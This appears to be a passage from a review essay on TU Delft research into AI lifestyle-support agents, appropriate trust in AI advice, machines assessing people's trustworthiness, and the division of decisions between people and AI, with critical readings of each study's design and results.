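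According to the specialists, general practitioners see these patients three or four times a year for about fifteen minutes. They rarely discuss a patient's values, partly because they lack time and partly because they have little training in asking about them. They usually start with practical matters and go deeper only if the first approach fails. This supports the order Chen and colleagues had proposed for alignment dialogues, which also leaves deeper reasons for later.

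The specialists then saw a storyboard about a patient who plans to exercise three times a week but records nothing for five days. When the agent asks why, he explains that his family was visiting. A few weeks later, the agent finds his grandson's birthday in his calendar, suggests that he discuss food with the practice assistant, and tells the assistant how important family is to him.

The specialists were most interested in the summaries, which could save time and spare patients from repeating themselves. The content would have to depend on the reader. A general practitioner would want only what affects medical decisions, such as why a patient is not following advice, while a diabetes nurse would also want to know about norms and values. They were sceptical about letting the agent suggest treatments. They also warned that a rigid script would fit badly with consultations, which tend to start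 from one topic and develop from there.

Privacy was another concern. In the storyboard, the agent concludes from one family visit that family matters to the patient, reads his calendar and reports its conclusion to his medical practice. That conclusion is harmless, but an agent could pass on a wrong or embarrassing one in the same way. The specialists wanted patients to know what the agent collects and why. Letting patients approve each summary before anyone else reads it would also help.

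Chen's abstract presents earlier diagnosis and easier discussion of sensitive subjects as benefits of such agents. Five people raised these as possibilities in one session. No patients took part, and there was no working system to try.

### Reading another person's reasons

A coach can only use what the agent has collected if it is in a form they can understand quickly. The fourth study compared three formats: the full dialogue, a list of reasons sorted by category, and an interactive circular display with icons that open short explanations. Ninety-four people from Prolific, mostly without professional coaching experience, each used one format to review eight fictional clients' cases. Every case had a short version, based on a dialogue of about 125 words, and a long version, based on a dialogue of about 250 words.

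After each case, participants chose the client's main reasons from several options and predicted what the client would do in a similar situation. The ranges below cover the short and long versions.

| Measure | Full dialogue | List | Interactive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about the reasons | 96–98% | 90–95% | 87–94% |
| Correct prediction | 46–62% | 49–62% | 48–59% |
| Seconds to a correct answer about the reasons | 48–70 | 36–44 | 46–60 |
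| Perceived usefulness (1–7) | 5.63 | 5.98 | 6.15 |

The full dialogue led to significantly more correct answers about the reasons than the list or the display, but the list was significantly faster. The display was no faster than the dialogue, but people rated it significantly more useful and easier to use, so a trial based only on satisfaction ratings would have favoured it.

No format helped people predict what the client would do. Chen reports that the longer versions did help, but the thesis gives conflicting results. The accuracy figures show more correct predictions after long versions, while the counts of correct answers given with the response times show more after short versions in all three formats. The short and long labels appear to be reversed in one of the two places, so it is unclear which length was better.

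Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about healthy living did worse on the questions about reasons. Chen suspects that they were overconfident, relying on what they already knew and reading less carefully. This would be a problem if it also applied to professional coaches, the intended readers. The study also did not test a summary written by a language model, which is now an obvious alternative to both the list and the display.

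The researchers wrote the dialogues themselves and treated everything in them as correct, so participants read accurate information about a stranger. This setup could not show whether users can find and correct a wrong entry in a record about themselves, as an explicit user model is meant to allow.

### Whether the support gets better

None of the participants in these studies received advice based on what they had told an agent. The focus groups read scripts, the chatbot stopped after its recap, the specialists saw a storyboard, and the last experiment used fictional clients. The studies therefore can't show whether alignment dialogues lead to better support, let alone whether they change behaviour.

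Chen acknowledges that the link to behaviour is an assumption, but supports it by citing work by Amal Abdulrahman and colleagues, who found that advice tailored to a person's own beliefs and goals strengthened the intention to change. However, people often intend to exercise and then do not, which is the problem the support agent was meant to solve.

Long-term use is also untested. Each participant in the online experiment had one conversation about one situation. Over several months, people might get used to the questions, or they might start giving whatever answer ends the conversation fastest. Those answers could make the user model worse over time.

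It is hard to choose criteria for judging whether an alignment dialogue has succeeded. If John realises through a conversation that he would rather swim than run, his record of planned runs will look like a failure. In *A human-centered perspective on research challenges for hybrid human artificial intelligence*, which Tielman co-wrote, Hao, Uusitalo and colleagues (2025) treat evaluation, including the choice of success criteria, as a separate challenge for lifestyle support, alongside understanding the individual user and dealing with the ethical implications.

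The wider field has the same gap. In *Social AI for a Healthier Lifestyle*, which Tielman also co-authored, Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues (2025) note that few people adopt AI-based health applications and there is little evidence that they work. They propose that such systems need four social competencies: supporting meaningful activities, giving explanations people can act on, helping people reflect, and strengthening the network of people around them. Alignment dialogues mostly fall under helping people reflect. The framework is meant to let researchers assess how much each competency contributes in real use, but the system was still under development when they described it.

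For a first field test, Chen suggests asking whether users find the advice relevant, whether they feel understood and whether the changes to the user model are credible. These are easier to measure than lasting changes in behaviour. But people may feel understood by an agent that responds politely and then sends the same reminder as before. A better test would give two groups the same agent and the same conversations, but let the answers change the advice in only one group. If users in that group did not find the next suggestions more suitable than the other group did, the conversations would not have improved the support.

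## Trust and the division of decisions between people and AI

Good advice helps people only if they trust it enough to follow it, but too much trust makes bad advice more harmful. Mehrotra illustrates both problems with the example of a driver, which could be a person or a machine. Someone who trusts an unskilled driver may end up in an accident, and someone who distrusts a good one may end up walking.

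Mehrotra's thesis is about how designers can help people trust AI systems appropriately. The Hybrid Intelligence programme paid for part of this research. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the programme's grant and the EU project Humane AI Net. In the thesis, Mehrotra names no funder for the experiment on similar values or the one on explanations that stress honesty, transparency or fairness.

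### Trust as a belief

Mehrotra treats trust as a belief about how trustworthy someone else is. A human *h*'s trust in an agent *a* is B_h(TW_a(h)), meaning *h*'s belief about how trustworthy *a* is towards *h*. Trust is appropriate if this belief matches TW_a(h), the agent's actual trustworthiness towards that person. The person over-trusts the agent if the belief is higher than this and under-trusts it if the belief is lower.

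Trustworthiness depends partly on who is trusting. Mehrotra uses a model from organisational research that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (good intentions towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). For example, Bob may be an equally able babysitter for Alice and Charlie. But Bob and Alice think the children should go to bed at eight, while Charlie prefers six, so Charlie has less reason to trust him. Similarly, a competent support agent can deserve less trust from a user whose values it does not share.

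### Trusting agents with similar values

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021), Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman tested whether people trust an agent more if its values are like their own. Each of the 89 participants first filled in a questionnaire that produced their ranking of ten values, such as security, power and tradition. They then imagined rescuing a hostage from a building, with advice from five agents. The first agent's advice promoted the participant's two highest-ranked values, the second agent's promoted the next two, and so on.

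All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. The rest of their advice depended on the values each agent promoted. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told people to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but let them choose their own equipment.

The design did not work as planned, because participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first. The researchers therefore ignored the intended order and compared each participant's ratings of similarity and trust. These correlated moderately (0.46), and similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. Most participants also chose to enter the building with the agent they had rated highest on both.

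Mehrotra and colleagues describe this as a positive effect of similarity on trust, but the study shows only that ratings of the two were correlated. Participants gave both ratings after reading the same short message, so someone who liked the advice might have rated the agent higher on both.

Mehrotra suspects that the design failed partly because of the scenario. Self-direction and universalism ranked high for many of the participants concerned, but security and stimulation were more relevant to a hostage rescue. A general questionnaire can't show which values matter in a particular situation. This supports using alignment dialogues, in which people are asked about one situation at a time.

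Other studies also suggest that shared values do not always produce trust. *How does value similarity affect human reliance* (2023) reports an experiment on ethical decisions in which an AI with dissimilar values influenced people's decisions more overall than one with similar values. When the person and the AI disagreed, however, people were more likely to change their minds if the AI's values were similar to theirs. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes simulations in which mismatched values reduced trust mainly when the risk was high. In these simulations, an extremely cautious person also came to have little trust in an equally cautious robot, because its caution seemed excessive when the risk was low.

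### Honesty, transparency and fairness

The next experiment measured both how much people trusted an AI agent and whether that trust was appropriate. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to estimate the calories in 15 dishes from photographs. In each round, participants picked one of four answers and then saw the agent's answer with an explanation. They indicated whether they thought the agent was better at the task than they were, and chose between its answer and their own. After seeing the correct answer, they could adjust a trust meter from 0 to 100. The agent was wrong in the same four rounds for everyone.

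Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. The baseline gave the data source, the estimated total and the answer. The honesty version added how confident the agent was and where it lacked training data. The transparency version described how the agent had reached its answer and showed a similar dish. The fairness version pointed out possible bias, for example that everyone who had labelled the ingredients for an Indian curry came from a western population and that none was listed as a chef.

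The researchers counted trust in the agent as appropriate if the participant believed the agent was better and chose its answer, and the agent had done at least as well as the participant. They applied the same test in reverse to participants who trusted themselves. Some participants chose against their stated belief, which the researchers called inconsistency.

| Share of rounds | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
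|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 42% | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Inconsistent, good outcome | 33% | 29% | 30% | 22% |
| Inconsistent, bad outcome | 8% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Too little trust in the agent | 12% | 16% | 15% | 9% |
| Too much trust in the agent | 5% | 5% | 7% | 9% |

Fairness was the only type of explanation that significantly increased appropriate trust, but it improved people's choices much less. The first two rows of the table, where participants chose whichever of the two had done better or one that had done equally well, add up to 75% for the baseline and 77% for fairness. The fairness explanations therefore mainly brought what people said about the agent into line with what they chose. Too much trust was also slightly more common with them, though not significantly.

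This resembles a 1994 finding by Bauhs and Cooke, cited in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In the calorie experiment, some participants also chose against their stated belief, hoping to protect their score and win a voucher.

Compared with the baseline, the honesty explanations raised the trust meter by about eight points in rounds where the agent was wrong and about three points where it was right. People forgave the agent's mistakes more easily, but their trust was appropriate barely more often. A company that measured success by the trust meter would pick these explanations, although they did not help people decide when to rely on the agent.

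Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to how well a system works. In a study of 40 people, which TU Delft lists among Tielman's publications, a robot's social behaviour increased both emotional and cognitive trust and made people more certain of their judgement. If the social behaviour doesn't make the robot more competent, the extra trust could easily be a mistake.

### Explanations for a policing system

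Predictive policing software uses data such as past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues tested whether explanations lead to appropriate trust in such a system. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. The Hybrid Intelligence programme and the EU projects TAILOR and Humane AI Net funded the study.

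In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a place to patrol. They then saw the AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw one as text, visuals or both. The explanations covered the factors behind the choice, the system's confidence and similar past cases. The assistant was hypothetical, and the researchers decided in advance when it would be right.

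No form of explanation produced more appropriate trust than giving no explanation. Officers who saw text and visuals together reported higher trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But the 12 officers were spread over four groups, so this difference depends on about three people. It did not appear among the 180 lay participants.

Lay participants rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation. The paper reports a sizeable effect, but its test statistic implies that the form of explanation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in these ratings. Twelve lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much work.

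Appropriate trust is difficult to identify in this experiment because two of the researchers' measures can conflict. One requires people to follow correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The other requires them to rely on themselves or the assistant, whichever is more trustworthy. In one round the assistant had good data and the participant had little experience of the area, but the assistant was still wrong. Relying on it was a mistake by the first measure and reasonable by the second, a conflict that will arise with any system that is reliable but not perfect.

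Such disagreements make studies of trust hard to compare. The review found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and studies of human-AI teams add concepts from psychology and computer science. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* with shared definitions, a list of open problems and guidelines for methods, drawn from three workshops. Their paper is a plan for future studies and does not settle which design works best.

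The policing experiment also left out the ethics of predictive policing and the people it affects, though both matter in judging whether the software deserves trust. Predictions based on police data can send patrols back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate, because patrols record more crime where they go. One retired officer considered AI in predictive policing "fundamentally wrong" and had little trust in it from the start. This distrust might be appropriate for a real system, but rejecting a correct suggestion would still count as an error in the experiment.

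Working with a system may teach people more about it than explanations do. In another experiment on TU Delft's list, 80 people did a simulated search-and-rescue task with a virtual agent that failed at one point. Some teams could or had to act jointly, while in others the person and the agent worked separately. In the teams with joint actions, trust did not fully recover after the failure, but it followed the agent's trustworthiness most closely. The researchers call this first evidence, and it comes from one simulated task.

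### Machines that assess people

To collaborate, the agent must also estimate how far it can rely on a person for a given task. Centeio Jorge, who researched this in the AI*MAN lab, calls it artificial trust.

An agent can't observe someone's skill or motivation directly. In a 2024 book chapter, Centeio Jorge, Tielman and others call such hidden qualities *krypta* and the behaviour that reveals them *manifesta*. The agent first needs to know which qualities matter for the task. If success depends only on being somewhere on time, punctuality may be enough. The agent then looks for behaviour that indicates these qualities, estimates them and uses the result to decide who should do what, or whether to offer help.

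A rescue robot may notice that a teammate keeps walking past heavy rubble. The teammate may be unable to move it, may think it isn't worth the time, or may not trust the robot to help. Centeio Jorge found that people often chose tasks by weighing benefits against drawbacks, such as reward against effort. The robot therefore needs to estimate whether a teammate is willing to do a task as well as able. It may also need to estimate how much the teammate trusts it, since people who distrust the robot are less likely to follow its instructions.

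A support agent has the same difficulty with a skipped run, and Centeio Jorge suggests a similar remedy, asking people directly about their competence and willingness. In one of the thesis's studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences in non-critical situations, but cared most about efficiency in urgent or high-stakes work.

Asking people helps only if they can answer honestly, and an employee who expects a manager to see the answers has a reason to overstate their willingness. Centeio Jorge warns that giving machines the power to distrust people could harm individuals or undermine their autonomy. One of the propositions accompanying the thesis is that "there is no ground truth for human behaviour models". An agent's estimate of a person is therefore hard to check, so it matters more that the person can see and dispute it.

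A study of 120 people, also on Tielman's publication list, tested five ways of showing people this estimate. The participants did a search-and-rescue task in a simple two-dimensional world with an agent that assessed their trustworthiness. The five methods differed in their use of text and graphics, their timing, and whether the agent explained its estimate or only displayed it. All the explanations increased people's trust in the agent and their satisfaction, but displaying the estimate graphically without an explanation did not.

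People apparently accept being assessed more readily if they know why. But the reported improvement is in trust and satisfaction, and the calorie experiment showed that trust can rise without becoming more appropriate. A persuasive explanation of a wrong estimate could lead people to accept an unfair division of tasks.

TU Delft's list includes no funder for this study, the experiment on joint actions or the firefighting experiment. Their topics fit the AI*MAN lab's work, and TU Delft lists early papers by both Centeio Jorge and Verhagen among the lab's publications.

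### Who decides in a fire

Verhagen's firefighting experiment, also on TU Delft's list, examined how a person and an agent should divide moral decisions. In a simulation, 72 people worked with an artificial agent that was meant to keep the less morally sensitive decisions and assign the more sensitive ones to its human partner. Participants could disagree with the agent and take a decision back.

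The researchers compared a more autonomous agent with a less autonomous one. They also varied what the agent showed when it assigned a decision: nothing extra, how much each feature of the situation had contributed, or the possible consequences.

People agreed more often with how the less autonomous agent assigned decisions. Moral trust and meaningful human control were also higher with this agent. Meaningful human control roughly means that people can direct what a system does and take responsibility for it. When the agent explained possible consequences, people disagreed more and took back more decisions, especially in morally sensitive situations.

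This need not conflict with Centeio Jorge's finding that people put efficiency first in urgent work, because that finding was about whether an agent should respect people's preferences for particular tasks. Someone may be happy to let a robot decide who carries the hose and still want to decide whether to send a colleague into a burning building.

The experiment is good evidence of what people prefer in a simulation, but the reported results do not show whether they made better decisions. Someone who takes back a decision after learning about its consequences may have understood the situation better, or may have become alarmed and chosen badly. Some moral decisions also have no agreed right answer. Researchers could still measure how many people the team rescued, how long it took, and whether participants stood by their choices afterwards.

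### When the team does worse than its better member

There is only poor evidence that a person and an AI system together decide better than either alone, although people often defend collaboration on those grounds. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content.

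Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the averages do not describe current systems. The pattern is still a problem for advocates of collaboration. Adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better than people at the task, and AI is now better than people at many more tasks.

In the policing study, for example, the investigation notes pointed to the right place in five of the eight rounds, and the AI assistant was right in four. The retired officers averaged about four correct decisions, so they would have done better by always following the notes. The lay participants averaged about three and would have done better by always following either source. The researchers set the right answers themselves, and participants could not know which source was more reliable overall, but people often face the same uncertainty with real systems.

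Tielman's co-authors and students give reasons besides performance for people and AI to work together. Centeio Jorge argues that "prioritising performance in human-machine teams is not sustainable" and wants systems that support well-being, safety and dignity. Verhagen and colleagues want people to keep control of morally sensitive decisions, partly because someone has to be accountable for them. Accountability is a good reason to involve people even when the AI would score higher, especially in disagreements about values, which no score can settle.

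But involving a person does not guarantee control. The lay participants who accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much work had the final say but exercised little judgement. Centeio Jorge also holds that more human oversight means more effort for the user. Giving a doctor the final say on every scan keeps the doctor responsible, but it leads to missed diagnoses if the doctor overrules a more accurate system.

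Dividing decisions between people and AI, as in the firefighting experiment, is more promising than having a person check all of them. The AI can handle routine decisions on which it is more accurate, and people can concentrate on those where values conflict or someone must be accountable for the result. This would avoid some of the losses found in the meta-analysis, but it depends on an agent that can recognise morally sensitive decisions and a person who is able and willing to make them.
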